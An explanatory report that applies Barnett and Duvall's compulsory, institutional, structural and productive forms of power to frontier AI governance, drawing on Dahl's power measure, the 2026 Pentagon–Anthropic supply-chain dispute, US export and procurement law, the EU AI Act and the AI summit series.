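# Compulsory, institutional, structural and productive power in frontier AI governance

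## The four forms of power and the parties that govern frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write text and code, produce images and work through long tasks in many fields. A few companies train these models, but many more organisations, from national security agencies to small testing nonprofits, have some say over how those companies build and release them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines AI governance broadly to include norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions, so the term covers a company's internal testing policy as well as a statute.

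People disagree about which of these organisations holds the power, partly because they use the word "power" to mean different things. *Power in International Politics* (Barnett and Duvall, 2005) sorts these meanings into four forms: compulsory, institutional, structural and productive power. It applies them to global governance and to the debate over American empire. No published study appears to apply all four forms to frontier AI, so the AI examples below, and the pairing of each form with a view about who decides, are this report's own.

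### The parties

Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the proposals of the five that have talked most about public rules: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other companies have also made safety commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most risk management was still voluntary then, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of the practices law.

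Developers cannot train models without compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which models run. Nvidia designs most of the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the data-centre capacity, and Microsoft and Google also develop models themselves. A few companies control much of the compute, capital and expertise, and Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, worries that governments will come to depend on the companies they are trying to regulate for the evidence that regulation needs.

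Among governments, the United States matters most, since most of the leading developers are American. Its federal government has so far dealt with them largely by agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tests models for national security risks before release under voluntary agreements with major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Some states have passed laws instead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers those of California, New York and Illinois, which deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. China has leading developers of its own. The European Union, which passes binding law for its members, is somewhere between a government and an international body.

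Evaluators test models and report on the models' capabilities. Some are public, like CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, and others are private, like the nonprofit METR. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some private evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a good deal of money into AI safety.

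International bodies have the least direct authority over developers. Governments have met at AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and in India in 2026. The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call for mandatory testing before release and proposed exploring a new international institution for AI. Komaitis supports the testing but has doubts about the institution.

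### The argument over the "faces" of power

Political scientists had been arguing about how to tell who holds power for half a century before Barnett and Duvall wrote. The usual starting point is Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, an article of 1957. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and "commanding" drivers to keep to the right, which they were doing anyway. Nobody would call that power. A policeman who diverts the same traffic does have power, because the drivers turn where they would otherwise have gone straight on. Dahl put this difference into a formula:

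M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

M, the amount of A's power over B with respect to x, is the increase in the probability that B does x when A acts to bring it about. Suppose a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance if his professor threatens to fail him for not reading it. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the two probabilities were equal, the professor would have no power over it.

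In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, and found that different people prevailed in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that a study of who wins decisions misses anyone who can stop an issue from coming up for decision. Steven Lukes added in 1974 that the powerful may also shape what people want, so that no grievance forms. Textbooks now present these as the first, second and third "faces" of power. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, thinks this history is unfair to Dahl. He argues that Dahl's 1957 concept already covered the later faces and that the dispute was about research methods. Lukes has conceded that the concept covers them, but he considers it too broad to be the one that guided the New Haven study.

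Barnett and Duvall acknowledge that their four forms resemble the faces of power. But they object that writers added the faces one at a time, each filling a gap left by the last, so the faces overlap and are hard to tell apart. Barnett and Duvall instead derive their forms from two dimensions.

### Two dimensions and four forms

Barnett and Duvall define power as the production, through social relations, of effects on actors that shape how far those actors can control their own fate. This definition is narrower than one that treats any effect one actor has on another as power, which makes the word nearly a synonym for cause. They count only effects on actors' capacity to determine their own circumstances, because they are interested in how such effects work to the advantage of some and the disadvantage of others.

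Their first dimension is the kind of social relation through which power works. In relations of interaction, an actor does something to another actor, and both are already what they are, as when a person points a gun and gives orders. Relations of constitution make the actors what they are and give them their capacities and interests, as when a social order makes one person a master and another a slave. The distinction roughly follows an older one between "power over" others and "power to" do things.

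The other dimension is how direct the relation is. When someone brandishes the gun, the connection between the two people is immediate and easy to trace. An international organisation's rules on who may join a debate or vote affect people at a distance, sometimes decades later. Crossing the two dimensions gives the four forms.

| | Direct relation | Diffuse relation |
|---|---|---|
| **Interaction** between actors who are already formed | **Compulsory power**: one actor directly controls another's actions or circumstances | **Institutional power**: actors control others indirectly, through rules and procedures that no single actor owns |
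| **Constitution** of the actors themselves | **Structural power**: two positions make each other what they are and carry unequal capacities | **Productive power**: widely shared categories and systems of knowledge shape what actors are and can think or do |

The dimensions describe where power works but do not limit what it can change. For example, a conqueror may use direct force to change how the conquered see themselves, and the definition of who counts as a refugee may immediately change what border guards do.

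**Compulsory power** is the form most people have in mind. Armies are its standard instrument, but Barnett and Duvall also point to multinational corporations that use their control over capital to shape the economic policies of developing countries, and to activists who shame governments into changing course. In AI, a government order that limits who may use a model would qualify. One example is the Trump administration's restrictions on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, which Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, lists among the events that have undercut the industry's talk of building AI for all humanity.

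**Institutional power** often works by keeping issues off the agenda. Barnett and Duvall give the example of the United Nations, where they say human rights, women's rights and children's rights never reached the agenda for decades after the Second World War. That overstates the history, since the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but it illustrates how an issue goes ungoverned when nobody may raise it. A possible AI case is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. Bengio and colleagues made the change after wide consultation and name a UN scientific panel as one place for the broader concerns, so the case shows that the agenda changed but not that anyone lost by it.

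**Structural power**, in Barnett and Duvall's sense, requires two positions that exist only through each other. Their classic examples are master and slave, and capital and labour. The relation gives the two sides unequal capacities before anyone acts, and it can shape what people take their interests to be, so that those in the worse position accept it. The nearest AI case is again capital and labour, now with companies investing in systems that they expect to do their workers' jobs. Data & Society's *The Big AI State* (2026) asks how the US government could use its power for a worker-driven agenda instead of the accumulation of capital. The term "structural power" has several meanings, and Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, separates three. Many works on AI, including *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), use it in the political economist Susan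 Strange's sense, which is closer to structural leverage, the advantage of owning something others depend on, such as chips.

**Productive power** works through the categories people use to make sense of the world. Unlike structural power, it does not depend on a pair of social positions, and it affects everyone, including the privileged. Barnett and Duvall's examples are labels for states, such as "rogue", "civilised" and "democratic", and the distinction in humanitarian law between "civilian" and "combatant", which protects some people and exposes others to death. The word "frontier" may have a similar effect in AI, since a law that places duties on frontier companies helps create a new kind of firm that publishes safety frameworks and answers for catastrophic risks.

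Barnett and Duvall's example of the UN's Global Compact shows several of these forms of power together in a voluntary commitment by companies. Firms signed up to nine principles of good corporate conduct, and the UN supplied rules that might constrain them (institutional power). Signing also gave campaigners a recognised standing to comment on a firm's record and shame it (compulsory power, resting on a role that the Compact's own discourse had created). The architects hoped that firms would come to see themselves as "socially responsible corporations" and follow the principles without any outside incentive (productive power). Barnett and Duvall describe what the Compact's designers imagined, but don't offer evidence that companies changed.

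### What counts as power

**Power need not be intended.** Barnett and Duvall give the example of a bombing campaign, in which civilians hit by mistake experience the power of whoever dropped the bombs. They therefore prefer to look at compulsory power from the receiving end. They present this as a break with Dahl, who, on their reading, requires A to want the change in B. Dahl's article is less clear. Its formula does not depend on what A intends, and Dahl illustrates this with a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn. Baldwin, however, thinks that "getting" someone to do something implies a purpose. Bachrach and Baratz explicitly include unintended power in a sentence quoted in *Lukes on power* (2010), which says that anyone who "consciously or unconsciously" raises barriers to the public airing of conflicts has power.

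The rule matters for AI because many of the parties did not set out to govern anything. If a cloud company cancels a data centre for financial reasons and leaves a small developer unable to train its next model, it has controlled that developer's circumstances without having any AI policy in mind. The rule also means that an analyst does not have to prove motive, which governments and companies in a dispute usually disagree about.

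Barnett and Duvall exclude free persuasion from power. If one actor convinces another by argument and the other freely changes its mind, they call that social causation. They also exclude collective choices that produce joint action. But they warn that wholly voluntary cases are rare and, on close inspection, likely to have uneven effects.

Much of American AI policy falls on this line. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes another voluntary document, from the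 White House and some of the leading AI companies, as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. On paper this is joint action, which does not count as power.

The verdict would change if a company that refused to sign would lose federal contracts or face a harsher law. Its signature would then reflect compulsory power, however friendly the ceremony. Even an agreement that everyone enters gladly may favor some parties later. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials and using a classified benchmarking process. A developer can choose whether to take part, but not how the government classifies its models. Barnett and Duvall similarly argue that international institutions that leave every member better off still produce winners and losers, because some members can use the rules better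 than others.

Legislative hearings are just as mixed. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a US Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI, where most participants represented the technology industry and worked to build narratives about AI's past, present and future. A witness who convinces a senator with good reasons has not exercised power over that senator. But the selection of witnesses may still involve institutional power, and a story about technology that everyone in the room takes for granted, including the senators, would involve productive power.

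**An institution that one actor wholly controls is a tool of compulsory power.** Institutional power requires some distance between the actor and the rules. Barnett and Duvall say that a dominant actor with total control of an institution possesses it, and can use it like any other resource to control others directly. They think such cases are rare. They also count an institution's power as compulsory rather than institutional when it acts in its own right, as the World Bank does with a borrowing country.

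A developer's own safety framework is a clear case of compulsory power. The developer writes the document, interprets it and can rewrite it, so any force it has over staff or customers is the developer's direct control. The *International AI Safety Report* is closer to institutional power, since it has an independent writing team and nominees from dozens of governments. CAISI is harder to classify. It is a federal office, and it would be an instrument of the administration if one administration could set its tests and dismiss its staff at will. But it can test a model before release only because the developer has agreed. To classify a body, one has to find out who can change its rules, because its name is not enough to tell.

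### Who governs, and what makes governing possible

Barnett and Duvall first presented their article at a conference with the title "Who Governs in Global Governance?", but they came to think that this question covers only half the subject. Compulsory and institutional power concern who governs, because one can look for the actors who exercise control, directly or through rules. Structural and productive power concern how actors gain the capacity to govern, and how bodies of knowledge create people and organisations that regulate themselves.

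California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, illustrates the difference. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law relies on frontier companies, which hold much of the relevant technical expertise, to design and carry out their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims. So the legislature, the companies and the verifying agencies each govern in part. This does not explain why the expertise sits inside the companies, or why skill in building a model should qualify anyone to judge its dangers. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024), perhaps the closest work on AI to this kind of analysis, makes a similar distinction between states that seek control over AI infrastructure and states that become competent as sovereigns through it. It predicts that public and private power will stay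 entangled, with companies and governments both cooperating with and contesting each other, and does not predict that companies will replace states.

Barnett and Duvall hold that all four forms of power operate at the same time in most settings and that none is the most basic. Writers on frontier AI nonetheless tend to emphasize one kind of cause, so they expect different outcomes in particular events, such as when a developer does not want to follow a government order.

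Four views of who or what holds the deciding power result. The first, based on compulsory power, is that governments hold it because they can compel a developer to act or to stop. The second, based on institutional power, is that it lies in control of venues, the bodies and processes in which people propose, draft and settle rules. The third is that the owners of compute, capital and talent hold it, which is related to structural power but mostly concerns structural leverage. The fourth, based on productive power, is that it lies in defining the problem, because describing AI as a matter of safety, security or innovation makes some remedies and authorities seem relevant and others irrelevant.

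## The view that governments hold the deciding power

The simplest of the four views is that governments hold the deciding power because every developer operates in some country and needs its permission to hire, export and sell. A company can lobby or sue, but a determined government can fine it, forbid its exports or jail its executives, and the company has no comparable power over the government. On this view, if governments have mostly left AI developers alone, they did so by choice and could change course.

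The sociologist Max Weber similarly defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out its will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Barnett and Duvall quote this definition when they introduce compulsory power. By this definition, people who think governments hold the deciding power need to show that companies would lose if they resisted, not that companies usually obey.

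### What officials argued in 2026

The officials who came closest to this view were arguing about one contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026).

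Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's main objection was about authority. He told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Days later, in a post reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over those decisions and wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide, "not unelected tech executives". This is an argument about democracy, since voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

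The Pentagon also argued that it could not rely on Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves). Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, and doubted that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding. Outside government, Eastman sided with Hegseth in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026), arguing that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

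According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic answered that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The company said it supported all other lawful national security uses.

Hegseth's first argument is mostly about who *should* decide. One can agree with it and still doubt that governments *do* decide, and his alarm about a veto suggests he thought a company might get one. The reliability argument is narrower still, because any customer may refuse to buy a product it distrusts. The Pentagon's right to drop a supplier doesn't show that it can make the supplier change. Showing that governments hold the deciding power would also require knowing how likely a developer is to give way, and on which issues.

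### Measuring a government's power over a developer

Applying Dahl's measure, M, to governments and developers requires naming four things. The *base* is whatever A can draw on, such as a budget or a legal power. The *means* is how A uses the base, often through a threat. The *scope* is the set of responses A can obtain, and the *amount* is M itself. Dahl thought a bare statement like "the President has power over Congress" was not very useful, and "governments have power over AI developers" has the same defect.

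In an example with invented numbers, a defence ministry wants a developer to accept a contract clause that allows any lawful use. The chance that the developer accepts is 0.2 if the ministry only proposes the clause, 0.5 if it threatens to cancel the contract, and 0.8 if it threatens to bar the developer from its whole supply chain.

- Threat to cancel the contract: M = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3
- Threat to bar the developer: M = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

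The same ministry might have almost no power over other decisions, such as how the developer trains its next model. M can also be negative. If the threat makes employees and customers rally to the developer and the chance of acceptance falls from 0.2 to 0.1, then M = 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

Dahl's measure works poorly when companies obey threats in advance. Suppose the ministry bars one developer while the others watch. A year later, another developer writes the any-lawful-use clause into its own first draft before anyone at the ministry has asked. The chance that it accepts the clause is now 0.85 without a threat and 0.9 with one, so M has dropped from 0.6 to 0.05. By Dahl's measure the ministry has lost nearly all its power over this clause, yet it gets the clause more often than before. The developer's fear has raised the baseline, which is the probability that it accepts without a threat.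 Dahl also requires A's attempt to come before B's response, and here the developer responds before the ministry makes any attempt.

One fix is to count the earlier punishment as the act. This compares 0.85 with the 0.2 that would have held if the ministry had never barred anyone, which gives M = 0.65. Nobody can observe that 0.2 any longer, so a researcher would have to look for evidence of it, such as older drafts of the developer's terms or internal messages about what happened to the first company.

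In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain. Both show how another company could change its terms out of fear without any new threat, but neither is evidence that one has.

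Dahl also worried about the opposite error, which he called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who guesses how the Senate will vote, and votes that way, looks influential in the voting record. Similarly, a government that orders only what developers already plan to do looks as if it always gets its way.

### The legal instruments

The following instruments all fit Barnett and Duvall's definition of compulsory power, though the lawyers and journalists who write about them don't use the term. They differ considerably in whom they can reach and how far courts can restrict them.

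The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department send a company a private "is-informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for an activity that may, in the department's judgment, involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, naming particular Chinese customers. The department doesn't publish the letters, and often follows them with broader public rules. Wilful violations of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

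The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on two Anthropic models probably rested on this authority, although the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere, including people in the United States. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California as an export, so a company may have to check the nationality of its own staff. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic switched the models off for all customers instead of sorting them by nationality. More customers therefore lost access than the order required.

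A company can apply for the licence, but it has little recourse if Commerce refuses. The 2018 Act exempts most of Commerce's actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge agencies in court. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that the department exceeded its powers. Because the letters are private, other companies may not know what the government considers dangerous.

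Two laws let the Pentagon designate a supplier a supply-chain risk and exclude it, and Hegseth used both against Anthropic. The older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" will do so. Under the 2018 law, the head of an agency acts on a recommendation from its acquisition and information chiefs and must conclude that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but it can postpone both if it finds the matter urgent.

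Hickey (2026) notes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company can challenge a designation under the 2018 law only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and must do so within 60 days of notice. How much protection this gives depends mostly on how judges read the word "manipulate" in the law's definition of risk. In Anthropic's case, two of three judges held that a supplier can manipulate a product with good intentions, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The third judge, Henderson, thought that neighbouring words such as "sabotage" limit "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts. On the majority's reading, a developer that openly restricts what its model will do can qualify as a security risk. A trial court in San Francisco struck down the designation under section 3252, a narrower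 law, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with that court's reading of it.

A designation's legal reach is also narrower than Hegseth's public threat. He ordered contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, on the law firm Wiley's site, reports that government lawyers later told the San Francisco court that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for their other work. A contractor that had read only Hegseth's post might well have dropped Claude altogether.

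The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president, and agencies to which the president delegates the power, require companies to put defence orders ahead of other orders. It is the closest the government has to a power to force a developer to supply it. The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails* reports that in February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs. It is doubtful that the Act goes that far. The Commerce Department's regulations allow a company to reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without its usual restrictions is a different product. The government could answer that it is the same model under a different contract, which is a fair description if the restrictions exist only on paper but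 a weaker one if the developer has trained them into the model. A court would have to decide. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

**Procurement terms.** A government can write what it wants into its contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This requires no finding of risk, and federal contracts usually let the government end them for its own convenience. A company that loses a contract may recover some costs, but it cannot normally make the government keep buying. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the Pentagon's threats over these terms a "chilling abuse of government power". That objection is stronger against the threats than against the clause, because a developer that doesn't want government business can decline the clause. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale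 Journal on Regulation*, likewise distinguishes the rarely used 2018 law that the Pentagon invoked from the ordinary procurement channels through which it could have wound down the relationship.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, remarks that the dispute could not have taken the same form in Europe. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does work differently, placing public duties on every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

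The Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Under the Act's timetable, developers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. Models already on the market before the first date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a European defence ministry still chooses its own suppliers. Constantin's remark therefore fits the Commission better than it fits the member states.

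Except for the Defense Production Act, all of these instruments work by cutting a developer off from a market, a customer or a contract. They can make a developer stop doing something, but getting it to build or supply what a government wants is harder. The threat of being cut off will do that only if the developer minds the loss enough.

### When the company controls the state

Companies can also control governments, and the Pentagon's case is some of the best evidence of this. In February 2026, according to Axios, Claude was the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work. Anthropic's terms of use therefore bound the Pentagon to limits that Congress had not written into law, for as long as it wanted that model.

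Training gives a developer another kind of control. Anthropic told the court that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". If so, a developer changes what its government customers can do every time it releases a model. This would be compulsory power even if the developer did not intend the effect.

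A company can also withdraw its service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. Microsoft's withdrawal probably could not stop the surveillance as long as another provider would host the data.

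The Pentagon was in a similar position, with a longer delay. Hegseth allowed six months for handing Anthropic's work to another provider, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic pointed out in court that the government was calling its product a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it. The six months are a rough measure of how long Anthropic's leverage over the Pentagon might last. It would last longer if no rival had a model as good, or if all rivals insisted on the same terms.

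### Shaming

Campaigners can exercise compulsory power without money or force. Barnett and Duvall mention the activists who pressed the Clinton administration to sign the treaty banning landmines. Campaigners often expose the gap between what a target says and what it does, a tactic that Rousseau (2018) examines in *Power, Mechanisms, and Denunciations*. Rousseau notes that such campaigns are the most widely used international tool in human rights but have had mixed results there.

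Frontier developers are easy targets for this tactic because they have published so many promises. In August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI organised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul summit commitments by releasing a model without timely safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments. A clearer success came in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the agreements within days, without any government ordering it to.

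Officials shame companies too. On the day he announced the designation, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. When an official who insults a company can also cancel its contracts, it is hard to know whether the insult or the threat of cancellation influenced the company. The OpenAI case is more useful for judging the effect of shame by itself, although the company may also have feared lawsuits and the loss of staff.

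### What would count against the view

Testing state primacy requires specifying in advance what the government wanted. If the Pentagon's goal was to avoid relying on Anthropic, the designation largely achieved it. If the goal was to get Claude on the Pentagon's terms, the designation had failed by the time the appeals court ruled in September 2026. Anthropic had still not dropped the two exceptions, though it said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. One refusal doesn't settle much, since a company might hold out once and give way later. It would be strong evidence against the view if several developers held out through severe penalties, or if a government withdrew an order because it could not do without the product.

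It also matters who counts as the government. The San Francisco ruling went against the president and Hegseth, but the judge is also part of the state. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the other case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. If "governments decide" covers both an order and the judgment that cancels it, no lawsuit could count against the view, though lawsuits can refute the narrower claim that the executive prevails.

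The phrase "whenever it chooses to act" is the hardest part of the view to test, because it treats every case of inaction as a choice. Testing it requires finding cases in which officials had the legal power to restrain a developer but didn't use it, and asking why. The view holds up if they considered using that power and preferred not to, but it is weakened if they held back because they needed the company's model or because only the company knew enough to judge whether the model was dangerous.

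## The view that control of venues decides

On this view, whoever controls the venue where rules take shape has the deciding power. A government that never uses its legal powers over a developer can still influence it, for example by hosting the meeting at which companies promise to test their models. The host chooses the guests and topics, and often writes the first draft of the agreement. A delegation that arrives later can object to parts of the draft, but it has little chance of introducing a proposal that nobody prepared in advance.

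People who write about AI summits and treaties rarely use the term "institutional power", but many of their complaints describe it.

### How a venue shapes the result

The simplest mechanism is keeping an issue off the agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz described. In January 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, made this complaint about the AI summits. It argued that the undertakings from Bletchley and Seoul covered future risks from the most advanced systems but offered much less on labour, competition and children's safety online. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, reports that the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 and that the co-chairs' summary picked out the protection of children as a recurring theme. The guest lists and the people setting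 the topics probably explain much of the difference, though public worry about children and chatbots had also grown since Bletchley.

Even when every issue is on the agenda, the order of business can decide the result. Suppose three delegations have to choose among rules on testing, a fund that gives poorer countries access to compute, and no agreement.

| Delegation | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
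|---|---|---|---|
| A | Testing rules | Fund | No agreement |
| B | Fund | No agreement | Testing rules |
| C | No agreement | Testing rules | Fund |

Two of the three delegations prefer testing rules to the fund (A and C), two prefer the fund to no agreement (A and B), and two prefer no agreement to testing rules (B and C), so every option loses to one of the others. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants testing rules can therefore get them by saving them for the last vote. The Marquis de Condorcet described circular majorities like these in the eighteenth century.

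Arranging the order of votes to get a preferred outcome works only if delegations vote for what they prefer at each step, and a delegation that anticipates the outcome can vote differently. Most AI meetings also work by consensus, which gives the advantage to whoever writes the draft, because the other delegations must either accept something close to it or take the blame for a failed meeting.

Membership rules can favour some countries for years. Before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that a core group should run the summits' work on advanced AI. Countries would qualify through criteria such as national AI capabilities or having a leading developer in their jurisdiction. The group would set the agenda on advanced AI, and only its members could bid to host a summit and vote on the bids. They suggested 15 countries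 and the European Union as members, with no country from Africa or Latin America.

Velasco and colleagues made their proposal because no other forum concentrated on the most capable systems and because they thought a small group could reach agreements that a universal body could not. Other countries would join a second track on AI in the public interest. Governments have not adopted the plan. Under it, Nigeria or Brazil could have discussed AI's benefits but would have had little say over its risks, which cross borders as easily as its benefits do.

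A country that dislikes its prospects in one forum can try to move the issue to another, a tactic that John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos called "forum-shifting". In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger patent and copyright rules, and developing countries resisted them at the World Intellectual Property Organization. The rich countries took the issue to trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return. The talks produced the 1994 TRIPS agreement, which binds every member of the World Trade Organization.

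Early arrangements can also outlast the people who made them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council owe their vetoes to the outcome of the Second World War and still have them more than 80 years later. Some early choices in AI governance have already carried over. At Seoul, companies agreed to present risk management frameworks in time for the Paris summit. Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the summit commitments. Britain, which had left the EU, therefore had some influence over how developers comply with European law.

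The political scientist Lloyd Gruber described the least obvious mechanism, which he called "go-it-alone power", in *Ruling the World* (2000). A few countries set up an arrangement that suits them, which removes the status quo for others. Suppose a country values the status quo at 5, but once the arrangement exists, staying out is worth 1 and joining is worth 3. The country joins, and this looks like free consent, but it would prefer that the arrangement had never been created. Gruber read Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement partly in this way, because an earlier deal between the United States and Canada had already put Mexican exporters at a disadvantage.

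The closest proposal in AI is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which suggests that the summits and the allied countries' AI safety institutes could grow into an international AI agency. The agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. A country that now buys chips freely might join such a scheme and still be worse off than before.

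Belfield thinks the threat is practical because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods controlled for nuclear reasons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The example is limited evidence for the venue view, because although the agency would write the conditions, outsiders would accept them to get chips.

### The summits grew faster than the guests' influence

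Britain invited about 100 people to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. China attended and signed the declaration, but on the second day a smaller group of governments that did not include China backed a plan for testing models with the companies. South Korea and Britain ran the Seoul summit together, mostly online. France hosted the next one in Paris, with India as co-host and more than 1,000 participants. India then hosted its own in New Delhi in February 2026 and recorded 600,000 participants, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026).

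New Delhi was the first summit that people could attend without an invitation, and it ran alongside a large AI exhibition. The 600,000 attendees therefore probably included many visitors who came to look round, while the 100 at Bletchley were there to talk to ministers. The growth in attendance is a poor measure of how many people had a say.

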